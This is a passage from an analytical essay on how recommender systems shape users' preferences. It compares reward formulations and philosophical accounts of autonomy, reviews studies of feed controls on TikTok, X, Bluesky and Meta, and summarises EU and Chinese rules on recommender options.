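| Initial reward | Those at the start | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Does nothing |
| Real-time reward | Those at each moment | Shows conspiracy theories | Does nothing | Nudges |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Does nothing |
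| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if they develop as they would without the system | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Final reward | Those at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | Nudges |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody chooses as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |

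Rules that favour starting preferences protect Bob but can trap people whose starting preferences are bad. The natural-shifts rule lets preferences develop only as they would have without the system, so it rules out helping people develop better preferences than those. It also fails Derek, because without the system he would go on longing to be a poet.

Rules that use current preferences reward changing Bob's preferences if the system plans far ahead, and can reward clickbait if it doesn't. One remedy is to forbid the system from changing how preferences develop, but in most of the examples this leaves the system unable to do anything.

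Judging by final preferences is even riskier. Showing Bob conspiracy theory videos over three steps earns only 100 points if they are scored by his reactions at the time, because he hates the first one. By the end, he approves even of that video, so scoring by his final preferences gives 300 points, compared with 30 for doing nothing. The system has this incentive to change his preferences even if it plans only one step ahead.

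Someone could instead pick the preferences that seem best and serve only those. This works if the choice is right, but it requires the judgement that the other rules are meant to avoid.

ParetoUD lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. Because every version has a veto, the natural Bob can block conspiracy theories, but the tired Diana can also block exercise.

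Owen has the same trouble. Suppose he starts out rating an hour of rock at 5 and an hour of fado at 4, and that one hour of fado permanently raises his rating of it to 9. These are the totals for ten hours:

| Whose ratings count | Only rock | Only fado |
|---|---|---|
| Owen at the start | 50 | 40 |
| Owen at each moment | 50 | 85 |
| Owen at the end | 50 | 90 |

If doing nothing means playing rock, ParetoUD rules out fado entirely, because every hour of it lowers the original Owen's score by a point. This holds even though he only mildly prefers rock and would come to love fado.

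Bob and Diana have identical scores, so a formula that uses only the scores gives the same answer for both. Anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana would also have to consider what the preference change is about and how the system causes it.

### Choosing for a changed self

According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Derek Parfit contrasted the theory that people should act on their present aims with the theory that they should do what is best for them in the long run. The initial-reward rule broadly corresponds to the first theory. Parfit also doubted that anyone could evaluate a life from outside time, since every evaluation is made at a particular moment.

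L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Richard Pettigrew replied in 2019 that they can decide by taking a weighted average of what their different selves value. In a simplified version of this calculation with Owen's totals, fado comes out ahead unless his earlier self gets at least 80 per cent of the weight. For Bob over three steps, the conspiracy theories come out ahead unless his earlier self gets more than about 65 per cent.

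A weight of 70 per cent on the earlier self would therefore give Owen his fado and leave Bob alone. But that result depends on the invented numbers, and the same weight would also leave Diana on her couch. Carroll and colleagues object that it is unclear how to choose the weights, and that people who reassess them at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans. Giving the influenced Bob less weight because of how he came to exist would assume an answer to the question the weights were supposed to settle.

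A related debate concerns nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein worried this test often goes wrong when a nudge changes people's values, since they may approve of the nudge only because of that change. Pettigrew uses the weighted-average account to develop an alternative. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting rule of thumb as requiring people to agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial.

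That rule applies to Bob, who objects beforehand, but it is less helpful for Owen, who would have had little opinion of fado before he heard it.

### Recommendations that help people understand themselves

Under all these tests, influence is something to limit or excuse. Brown argues that recommendations can also make people more authentic, because people need to understand their own desires as well as act on them. His example is Ellie House, the journalist with the "sapphic" playlist. If she recognised something already true of her, the recommendations revealed a desire without creating it. A measure of how much her feed had changed her preferences might not distinguish revealing a desire from creating one.

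The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms tell us about our own minds. If a health band tells you that you are angry and you simply believe it, you are no longer making up your own mind. Algorithms also generalise from groups, and people feel entitled to be exceptions. Brown replies that the recommendations prompted a question, which House answered herself instead of deferring to them. Brown adds that it can be rational to learn from people like oneself, as someone deciding whether to have a child might ask how similar people have found parenthood.

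By the same reasoning, Owen's app could show him that most listeners like him who tried fado were glad a year later. This is useful information, but those listeners are judging after their preferences changed, as he would be, and converts to conspiracy theories may also be glad they changed.

Brown worries that too much control could prevent discoveries like House's. This worry applies most to requests the system can fill without comparing users, such as ten random cooking articles from one newspaper each day. His remedy is to tell users which groups they resemble. This could help someone like House, but a message about LGBTQ+ viewers on a shared television could also reveal something she wasn't ready to tell her family.

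### Owen's result under each test

| Test | Does it accept the change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Colburn) | Yes | His love of fado would survive the explanation. |
| History (Christman) | Probably | He may resent the company without rejecting the music. |
| Earlier meta-preferences (Ashton and Franklin) | It depends | He passes if he had asked for new music. If he had no view, there is no verdict. |
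| Consent to the method (Ashton and Franklin) | No | Nobody asked him. |
| Bounded influence (Kanwal and Tran) | Probably not | The change is very large, unless he would have found fado anyway. |
| Starting preferences | No | He slightly preferred rock. |
| Preferences at each moment | Yes | The later enjoyment outweighs the first hour. |
| Final preferences | Yes | He is glad of every hour. |
| All preferences (ParetoUD) | No | His earlier self loses a point an hour. |
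| Approval before and after (Pettigrew) | Unclear | He had no informed view beforehand. |
| Weighted average of selves (Pettigrew) | Yes, in most cases | Fado wins unless his earlier self gets at least 80 per cent of the weight. |
| Self-understanding (Brown) | Partly | He has found something he loves, but he doesn't know why the app offered it. |

The tests that reject Owen's new taste do so mostly because it is new, which seems a bad reason. Two other facts better distinguish him from Bob. Bob clearly objected to the change in advance, while Owen had at most a mild preference for something else. Unlike Owen's, Bob's new preference also rests on false beliefs.

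Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, epistemic integrity, requires that a system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would count against a feed that made Bob believe conspiracy theories, or one that gave users a false idea of what everyone else was watching. It wouldn't help Ruth, who knows that the political clips are mostly shouting and watches them anyway. Her case depends on her earlier wish to stop watching them.

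### What the tests imply for options

If a preference must survive disclosure to count as the user's own, users need explanations that contain the real reasons for a recommendation. Brown argues that users who are told "Because users like you enjoyed this" need to know whether "like you" refers to behaviour, location or both, and how much each counts. For Owen, a complete explanation would also mention the cheap recordings. Some systems use models that people can interpret from the start, while others explain their recommendations afterwards without revealing much about how the ranking works. Such an explanation may be plausible but leave out the reason that would have changed the user's mind.

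A user who rejects how a preference arose could reset their profile. A selective reset would suit most people better than a complete one, since someone who wants to erase two years of angry clips may want to keep six years of recipes. But a reset deletes only the company's record of a taste, not the taste itself. The feed may not change much either if the user still follows accounts that the old ranking introduced, as the experiment on X suggests. If Owen reset his profile and searched for fado the next morning, he would at least know that he didn't need the app to recommend it.

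Services need to prompt users for their meta-preferences, and the timing matters. A service could ask new users how they would like their tastes to develop, save the answer and show it to them a year later beside what they now watch. Users could then keep the old wish or drop it deliberately. Ashton and Franklin also suggest telling users what the system has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and treating the inference as an anomaly if the user disagrees. *Tasteply* (2026) describes a prototype that separates lasting tastes from situational ones and lets users adjust each. This might help Owen decide whether he loves fado generally or mainly while driving, but the exploratory study had only five participants.

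If a limit is set relative to a baseline, users have a reason to want unpersonalised samples. Once a month, Owen's app could play him ten songs chosen without his profile, so he could hear how far his usual recommendations had drifted from the rest of the catalogue. The sample wouldn't be neutral, because someone still has to decide whether to draw it from all songs or only popular ones. It would also do little for the self-understanding that Brown values. House learned something because the recommendations seemed to be about her, and she would have learned nothing about herself from a random playlist.

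Rules that protect every version of a person favour small trials that are easy to undo. Applied strictly, ParetoUD would forbid playing even one fado song, but a curious listener would hardly object to hearing three minutes of fado and then being asked whether to play more.

A suggested song needs fewer safeguards than a feed that learns over months what keeps someone subscribed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that requirements for disclosure, reversibility and reflective endorsement should be stronger the more power a system has over people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran likewise want requirements to grow with a system's influence. By that standard, Owen's app could add the first fado song without asking, but it should have explained its recommendations well before fado made up most of his listening.

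## Whether users find the controls, use them and get what they ask for

A setting can support someone's autonomy only if the person knows about it, can find and use it, and gets roughly what they asked for. An explanation of why Owen's app started playing fado doesn't help him if it is three menus deep and he never looks there. The losses at each step compound. If half the people who want fewer political clips know that a control exists, half of those find and use it, and it works for half of those who use it, the control helps only one in eight of the people who wanted it.

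### Knowing that a setting exists

Older research on Facebook suggests that many users don't know which controls exist and struggle to find them. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) gave 75 people a list of 35 Facebook settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which ones existed. About half did no better than chance. The researchers also asked 36 people, in person, to find some of the real settings, and everyone struggled with at least one. But when they took the same people on a guided tour of the settings, 94 per cent changed something.

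Some of them may have changed a setting just to be cooperative, and Facebook has redesigned its menus since then. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to assume that people who leave a feed's settings alone are happy with it. Ruth has never opened her settings, and even on Dworkin's later account, an unused option counts towards her autonomy only if she knows it is there.

Some people know about the controls and doubt that they matter. Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, an older survey of American adults, found that notable shares of users thought ordinary people had little control over the feed and had never tried to influence it. In Harambam and Makhortykh's (2019) *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, which held focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers, one participant similarly said that new controls would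 give only "an illusion of transparency and control" while the company went on collecting data. Another had considered the controls but wouldn't bother with them, because scrolling through a news site's existing headings and sections was no trouble.

People can also be wrong about a setting they have already used. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier work on Facebook users who had chosen to sort their feeds chronologically. Facebook switched them back to its own ranking after a while, and they didn't notice.

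### The power of defaults

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Some users keep it because they don't know there is an alternative, some because they intend to switch but never do, and others because they assume the company chose what suits most users.

Companies can predict quite precisely how many people will use a control. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute analysis of European risk assessments and American court cases, reports that Meta correctly predicted internally that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional "take a break" feature. A company with that forecast knows that offering the feature as an option will change almost nothing. The analysis also reports that TikTok's leadership initially required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent. Of Ruth's ninety minutes, that would be at most four and a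 half. The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues cut screen time by 16 per cent, so a tool that worked as well would have exceeded TikTok's cap.

There are few public figures on how many people choose a non-profiled feed. As a rough guide for one platform, about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X were already using the chronological feed when they joined the study. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because the participants were active users who had volunteered and X's chronological feed is fairly easy to find.

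Opinion polls suggest more people dislike profiling than avoid it. The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed* describes a poll in which 55 per cent of EU residents said they were uncomfortable with behavioural profiling, which was the default on all the major platforms. Campaign groups that want the default changed commissioned the poll, and respondents could say they were uncomfortable without giving anything up. Some people who object to profiling may also still prefer it to the alternative. When TikTok announced its non-profiled version for Europe, Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations* reported that it would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world.

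A default doesn't necessarily make anyone less autonomous. Every feed needs some initial settings, and people who know the alternatives and are content with the default have no reason to change it. But the company can't tell these people apart from people like Ruth using its data.

### Prompts inside the feed

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested asking people about their preferences while they watch, using a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Fifteen people used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. All could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. For eight, the extension also put short questions and suggestions in the feed. One question was whether a video about human culture counted as the "fun facts" the user had asked for. The other seven had to open a separate page to change anything.

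Both groups wrote down similar numbers of preferences, so they seem to have been about equally interested in shaping their feeds. But the people with prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the seven without prompts made one refinement in total. One of the seven forgot that the extension existed, and called it "out of sight, out of mind".

Videos of the kind they had asked to see also made up more of the prompted group's feeds, at 49 per cent compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The prompts probably don't explain all of this difference, because the extension also worked on the prompted group's feeds automatically. It searched for suitable videos, then played and liked them in a background tab so that YouTube would recommend more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much unwanted material they saw. The participants were friends and acquaintances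 of the researchers, who paid them $80 each.

The number of refinements is more relevant to autonomy. People in both groups could say what they wanted on the first day, but hardly anyone returned to the question without a reminder. If a user fills in a settings page once, it records what they wanted that day, but their clicks keep changing the feed afterwards.

### What happens after "Not Interested"

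Finding and using a control doesn't help users if their feed stays the same. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. The topics were cooking, fitness and sports betting.

In the first phase, an account searched for one of these topics and watched 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, playing the on-topic ones to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking videos made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for the account that watched them and 8.5 per cent for a comparison account that skipped everything.

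To compare different ways of losing interest, the researchers needed several accounts with the same viewing history. They recorded the data that the first account's app sent to TikTok about its For You viewing, altered it to appear to come from new accounts, and sent it again. When they tested this method, four cloned accounts received cooking videos at about the same rate as the original and at a much higher rate than accounts with no history.

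They then ran a preliminary test with six clones of a cooking account, each of which went through another 200 videos. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested".

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed | Roughly, in 200 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 30.5% | 61 |
| Skipped | 16% | 32 |
| Marked "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 10 |

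The button reduced the share of cooking videos to about that of an account that had never shown interest in cooking. The accounts had watched each video before marking it, so the explicit signal outweighed the implicit one. Ruth could therefore watch a clip to the end, regret it, press the button and still expect fewer clips like it. The true shares are probably somewhat higher than those in the table, because the language model that labelled the videos from their descriptions and hashtags missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a comparison with human labels.

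The main experiment repeated the comparison five times for each topic, or fifteen runs in all. In a second phase of 200 videos, accounts either skipped videos on the topic or marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared over time. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs and about as well in the other five.

In the third phase, which also lasted 200 videos, half of these accounts resumed watching videos on the topic, while the other half carried on as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more on-topic videos than its twin that had not.

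| Topic | Share of the feed after showing interest | Share without any interest | Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | Runs in which it returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic returned in eleven of fifteen runs after skipping and in five after selecting "Not Interested". The effect of an explicit request therefore lasts longer than that of a change in behaviour, but it doesn't always last.

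Betting returned least often, perhaps because betting videos were rare to begin with. They made up only 1.5 per cent of an ordinary feed, or three videos in 200, and an account can't start watching them again unless some appear. This is a simpler explanation than TikTok taking more care with a sensitive subject. With five runs per topic, the difference could also be chance.

These results are better than many users would expect. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022 and found that they did little to stop unwanted recommendations. Barua and colleagues also describe the effect of negative feedback on YouTube as limited. TikTok may respond more strongly, but its users have complained too. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the complaints and the audit can both be valid, because a large reduction may still fall short of what someone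 expects. Few people would mind seeing ten cooking videos in 200, but someone recovering from an eating disorder could find even ten dieting videos too many.

Real users are also less consistent than the automated accounts, which pressed the button every time, had only one interest and never liked, shared or commented on anything. Users must also find the button, which appears only if they open the "Share" menu or hold a finger down on the video. Few people who want to get rid of a video will think to look in the "Share" menu.

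### A changed mind or a broken resolution

Users sometimes welcome the return of a topic they once rejected, although the word "relapse" suggests that something has gone wrong. Suppose Tom marks every recipe "Not Interested" after moving into a flat with no kitchen. A year later he moves again and starts watching recipes. He would be annoyed if the app kept hiding them because of his old request. Ruth marks political clips "Not Interested" for a week, then watches six of them after a terrible day at work. If the app starts recommending them again, it has treated one bad evening as a change of mind.

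In both cases, the data show a series of rejections followed by a series of completed videos. The audit can't show which description fits, because there were no real users behind its accounts who could change their minds. It also provides little evidence of how quickly a lapse of one evening would undo Ruth's work, since the accounts that returned to a topic watched every video on it for a whole phase.

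On Frankfurt's account, Ruth's request expresses a wish about which desire should move her. Her viewing is poor evidence that she has dropped that wish, because it shows only which desire did move her.

But a service that never let behaviour override a request would hold Tom to his earlier request, just as a recommender that kept serving Bob's initial preferences would hold Bob to them if he changed his mind. The obvious remedy is to ask: "In March you asked for fewer political clips. Do you still want that?" It would be better to ask Ruth at breakfast than at half past ten at night.

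Asking users about everything would be tiresome, so the rule could depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Tom loses a few seconds if recipes return too early, but someone trying to stop gambling could lose their rent money if betting videos do. A service could reasonably resume recommending recipes once a user watches some, but resume recommending betting videos only if the user explicitly asks.

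### Controls that do nothing

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues tested a real version of Ruth's disconnected slider. They gave people a Twitter feed with a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts were, but for some people it only shuffled the feed. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Dworkin worried that options bring blame, and when the feed didn't match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves, even though their choice had no effect.

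A larger study found much less of this. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, showed Twitter feeds with a working slider, a fake slider or no slider to 762 people from a representative panel of American households. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

The study also compared four explanations for the effect. People might see an improvement because they expect the slider to produce one. They might enjoy clicking things. They might like having a control even if they never use it. Or they might find a shuffled feed more interesting than a chronological one. Only the people who used the slider became more satisfied, which fits the first explanation and counts against the idea that having a control is enough to please people.

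These results make satisfaction a poor test of whether a control works. A fake control can raise satisfaction slightly, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that using real social media controls hardly affected it. Kaplan and colleagues used a better test by counting the videos.

### What people do with controls that work

Researchers can learn which wishes people are able to turn into a feed by giving them a working control. For *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a version of Bluesky that let users set up feeds and adjust them while reading. In the first of two studies, seven people spent about an hour each choosing sources, filtering posts by author or keyword, and weighting what they wanted to see more or less of. All seven felt they had more agency than on the platforms they normally used.

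But they couldn't always express what they meant. One person who wanted less politics could find no keywords that covered it and demoted certain authors instead. This changed the feed but didn't express the wish for less politics.

For the second study, the researchers added more ways for users to say what they wanted, then had ten people try three versions. All three used the same ranking method and differed only in their controls.

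| Version | Controls | Agreed that they trusted its interpretation | Agreed that the controls interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Buttons on each post for seeing more or less like it | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Middle | Also filters, typed requests and a visible list of stated preferences | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Full | Also clickable topics inside posts, weights, explanations and a history that users could undo | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

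The simple version let users say that they disliked a post but not why. One participant kept pressing "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred a dislike of art and design. The middle version let users give a reason, but the filters mostly matched exact words. Someone who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic", which few papers contain. The full version let users click on the part of a post they had in mind. One participant used this on a post about Elon Musk and podcasts to ask for more of one and less of the other.

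More controls didn't always mean more effort. Four of the ten found one of the less capable versions more demanding, mainly because they had to correct the system when it misunderstood them. This qualifies Dworkin's point about the burden of deciding, since a few extra controls can save effort if they make mistakes easier to fix. However, the extra controls here also interfered with reading more often.

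Participants disagreed most about weights. In the invented example of two election posts, a user could sensibly set the weight on comments to zero. In practice, one participant complained that weights left the burden on "my calibration" and set one without reading the number. Another missed weights most when they were removed, because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of a word. A user who sets a number at random influences the feed, but this doesn't make the feed reflect anything about them.

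Even in the full version, nine of the ten used the simple buttons, and only four typed a request. Five said curating a feed was at odds with their reasons for opening one. They were more willing to put in the work when the subject mattered to them. One would do a lot for research papers but little for travel or food. Seven expected to react to posts constantly but check their list of preferences only every week or two. One of those seven expected to use the visits mostly to clean up after the quick reactions.

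Goyal and colleagues recruited mostly people who work or study in science and technology, and each session lasted little more than an hour. Participants also seem to have favoured whichever version they tried first. Three of the five people who tried the middle version before the full one preferred the middle version, while four of the five who tried the full version first preferred the full one. The study is better evidence of what users wanted but couldn't express through the controls than of which version they would choose for long-term use.

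*Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports a longer study, in which 22 people in six countries used a film recommender for 53 days. The recommender was "federated", meaning that each person's viewing history stayed on their own device and only updates to the model left it. Users could switch between ordinary personalised recommendations and a list in which 60 per cent of the titles came from more varied genres. They could also stop contributing to the shared model.

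The users changed settings 248 times in total, or about 11 times each on average, though a few keen users may account for most of the changes. They clicked on 65.4 per cent of the personalised recommendations and 62.1 per cent of the varied ones, and rated the system 3.93 out of 5. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation when they can choose. With only 1,867 recommendations in total, the gap is small enough to be chance. More importantly, click rates don't show which list people chose. Someone might choose the varied list to broaden their taste, knowing that they will like fewer of the films. A company that judged the two modes by clicks would ignore the wish that user had expressed through the switch. The settings changes are better evidence about autonomy, since they show people continuing to use a real choice over seven weeks.

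### Buttons with and without a response

Both studies were very small. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large-scale test by Meta. The full system accepts typed and spoken requests, but the test used only buttons. When a user gave feedback on a post, a language model suggested reasons specific to that post, such as a particular subtopic or style. The system then removed posts that clashed with the user's stated wishes and re-ranked the rest by a weighted average of how well each post fitted those wishes and how much engagement Meta predicted.

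The test ran for several months on adult users in the United States and Canada. A second version had the new buttons but not the removal and re-ranking. The table compares both versions with Meta's usual system.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68%, not significant | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13%, not significant | −2.74% |
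| Interest in new subjects | −0.03%, not significant | +0.16% |

Users who had both kinds of button picked the tailored reasons about three times as often as the standard ones. But without the re-ranking, the feed did not improve, even though the buttons got more clicks. A company that measured only how often people used its controls would have called that version a success, although it did almost nothing for users.

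The improvements from the full system were also small. If the averages include the many users who never pressed a button, they may understate how much the system helped people who asked for something. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely use the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking, so the default determines what most users see even when a control works.

The study supports the argument that explicit requests add information to what a model learns from behaviour. Meta's ordinary ranking includes a prediction, learned from behaviour, of how likely someone is to click "Show Less" on a post. Xu and colleagues compared this prediction for posts that fitted users' stated wishes and posts that went against them. It was almost identical, with a 90th percentile of 0.208 for posts that fitted and 0.199 for those that didn't.

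Dismissals and dislikes measure annoyance, and a less annoying feed doesn't necessarily serve the user's own aims. Ruth rarely dismisses political clips, because she watches them, so her evenings could improve a great deal without any change in how often she dismisses or dislikes a clip. Those counts could also fall while her evenings stayed the same.

### Sliders for political news

People can also use controls in ways that others would not choose for them. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) used data they had collected in late 2021 from 102 Americans, who each rated 30 political articles in about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also had sliders showing the political stance and level of interest the system had inferred for each of 11 topics, such as taxes and abortion,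 and could move any slider to get different articles.

Each article had a stance from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and its extremeness was its distance from zero. Liu and colleagues divided the users into three groups by how extreme their recommendations were at the start.

| Starting recommendations | Change in extremeness with sliders | Did it differ significantly from voting alone? |
|---|---|---|
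| Most extreme | −0.40 | Yes, fell more |
| Middle | −0.43 | Yes, fell more |
| Least extreme | +0.15 | Yes, rose instead of falling |

Each group had only about 17 slider users, and the rise in the last group was not significant on its own. But the pattern makes sense if people were correcting a system that had misjudged them. The researchers suggest that users may be looking for a "sweet spot".

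All three rows are evidence that sliders gave users more autonomy, because people with sliders moved their feeds further than people without them. Someone who hopes that user control will make politics calmer will like the first two results but not the third. However, a control that could only make the news more moderate would serve the designer's aims better than the user's.

The range of political stances narrowed by about the same amount in both halves of the study. This can happen even as the news becomes less extreme. Suppose a reader's top ten articles are five from the far left and five from the far right. If ten centrist articles replace them, extremeness falls from 2 to 0, but diversity also falls, from 0.43 to 0 on the study's scale, because every article has the same stance. Users could set the average stance on each topic with a slider but couldn't set the spread, so they couldn't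 ask for both sides of an argument about taxes.

The people with sliders enjoyed the system less, but felt they had learned more about how news recommenders work. Those without sliders agreed that they had seen a diverse range of views, then agreed much less after seeing a chart of what they had read. A company that kept whichever design people enjoyed more would remove the sliders. Christman's account of autonomy gives a reason to keep them, since people can't accept or reject an influence on their reading if they are wrong about what they have been reading.

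### Users who can't yet say what they want

All these controls are less helpful to people who know only that they are bored. In interviews with 12 daily users of two Chinese apps, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* found that all 12 had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but could not say what. Eight kept scrolling. Four had opened the search box and given up, and one of them described staring at it without knowing what to type.

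The paper's remedy is a system that starts the conversation. After about 20 posts, it offers to describe the feed, for example as 75 per cent food and fashion with occasional pauses on travel. It then suggests a few directions, such as more travel, less food or a complete surprise, and gradually mixes in new posts. In a laboratory study with 28 people, users of this system explored 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for people who had to start a conversation with a chatbot themselves, most of whom typed nothing.

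The description may do more for users' autonomy than the suggestions. Several interviewees were surprised by how narrow their feeds looked, although the researchers had deliberately filled those feeds with two or three subjects. Someone who learns that three-quarters of their feed is food and fashion can consider whether they want that. The suggestions are less neutral, because the system bases them on what it has already inferred. A person who picks "more travel" may be discovering an interest or just accepting the first suggestion, and exploring more categories in one session doesn't show which.

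Harambam and Makhortykh tried suggestions that don't depend on a user's history. Their prototype offered rankings with names and purposes: the Explorer for news from unfamiliar territory, the Diplomat for views from the other side of politics and the Wizard for surprises. A reader can choose one of these without naming a topic. Participants liked controls best when they could connect them to a personal goal, though they saw only a mock-up with dummy text in place of articles.

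Some people don't want to specify everything even when they can. Six of the ten participants in the second Pilot study wanted more variety or balance, or a steady supply of unfamiliar things, but none of the three versions let them ask for this directly. One wanted about 10 per cent of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. This is a clear wish about how their tastes should develop, and a service could offer it as a single switch.

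## Who should provide the options, and whether offering them is enough

The company usually decides whether such a switch exists. If unfamiliar posts lower engagement, it may decide against the switch, and users can do little about it unless a law requires the option or somebody else can build it. Some people conclude that users have a claim to meaningful options and that the law should secure it. Others expect little from such a law, because they think options move responsibility onto users while the platform still sets the default, chooses which options to offer and keeps the profit.

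### A claim against the company

When the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) took Meta to court, it pointed out that many people, especially young people, get much of their news from social media. If a ranking largely determines which news they see, choosing a ranking is a bit like choosing a newspaper, and a company shouldn't be able to withdraw that choice because engagement fell. A legal right to that choice would also make Ruth's power over her feed more secure, which matters on Oshana's account of autonomy.

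A duty to offer options also spares the government from deciding what a good feed contains. This matters in the United States, where the constitution protects free speech. Diab explains that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan and four other Supreme Court justices suggested that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts. A law that dictated the ranking would therefore probably be unconstitutional. Under a law requiring a choice of rankings, the company could still offer its own to anyone who wanted it. Diab thinks such a law would be justified even if courts treated it as a limit on speech, because it would protect autonomy and democratic debate. The justices did not address whether it would be justified.

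### The burden on users

The argument against relying on options is that a company can offer them and change almost nothing. Meta knew that almost no teenagers would use its optional break, so it gave up very little by offering one and could still point to the feature when criticised. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made a general version of this argument in 2022. They had long favoured policies that help individuals choose better, but came to believe that these policies distract from changing the system in which people choose. They added that companies opposed to regulation have often encouraged this distraction.

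Options are also an inefficient way to fix a common problem. If a million users each spend ten minutes removing the same unwanted clips, that takes about 167,000 hours in total, when the company could have changed the default once.

Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the EU's Digital Services Act, proposed that platforms switch off personalised recommendations unless a user asked for them, according to reporting by Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv reposted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*. The proposal failed, and the Act instead required the largest platforms to offer at least one alternative without profiling.

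The burden-shifting argument is convincing as a case against substituting options for better design, but much weaker as a case against offering options at all. Under Schaldemose's proposal, people who liked personalised feeds would still have needed a way to switch them on, and no default suits both Ruth and her neighbour. People on both sides can accept that users need some choice, that a choice that keeps resetting is inadequate, and that companies have duties to users who never open the settings. They disagree about how much a company has done for its users once it has given them a good option.

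### What the law requires in Europe and China

The Digital Services Act combines both approaches. The Council of the EU (2022) published the text, and these are the most relevant provisions:

| Articles | What companies must do | What they still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 27(1) and 27(2) | Explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommenders, why some matter more than others, and any options for changing them | The parameters, and whether to offer options |
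| 27(3) | Where there are several options, let users select and change their choice at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranking happens | Which options to offer |
| 38 | On very large platforms, offer at least one option for each recommender that does not use profiling | How that option ranks posts, and which feed is the default |
| 25 | Avoid designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair free and informed decisions | Any design that does none of these |
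| 34 and 35 | On very large platforms, assess systemic risks at least yearly and take effective measures against them | Which measures to take, if they work |

A platform counts as very large if at least 45 million people in the EU use it each month and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated it as such.

Article 27 gives users access to options that already exist, but it doesn't oblige a company to create any. A company using the invented formula that ranked two posts about a local election would have to explain that comments affect the ranking and why, but it would not have to let anyone change how much comments count.

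Article 38 creates a modest option, since a non-profiled feed doesn't have to be chronological. A feed of the country's most argued-about posts would qualify, and Ruth might find it worse than the one she has. Articles 34 and 35 are closer to what critics of options want, because they apply whatever users choose. They require platforms to examine their recommender systems, among other things, for risks that include harm to elections and to people's mental wellbeing.

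China's regulations on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, contain a similar rule but have no threshold of 45 million users, so they also cover smaller services. Article 17 requires providers to offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If the user switches it off, the provider must stop immediately. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags used to target them. This right goes beyond the European minimum because it would let Ruth delete a "political argument" tag and keep the rest of her profile.

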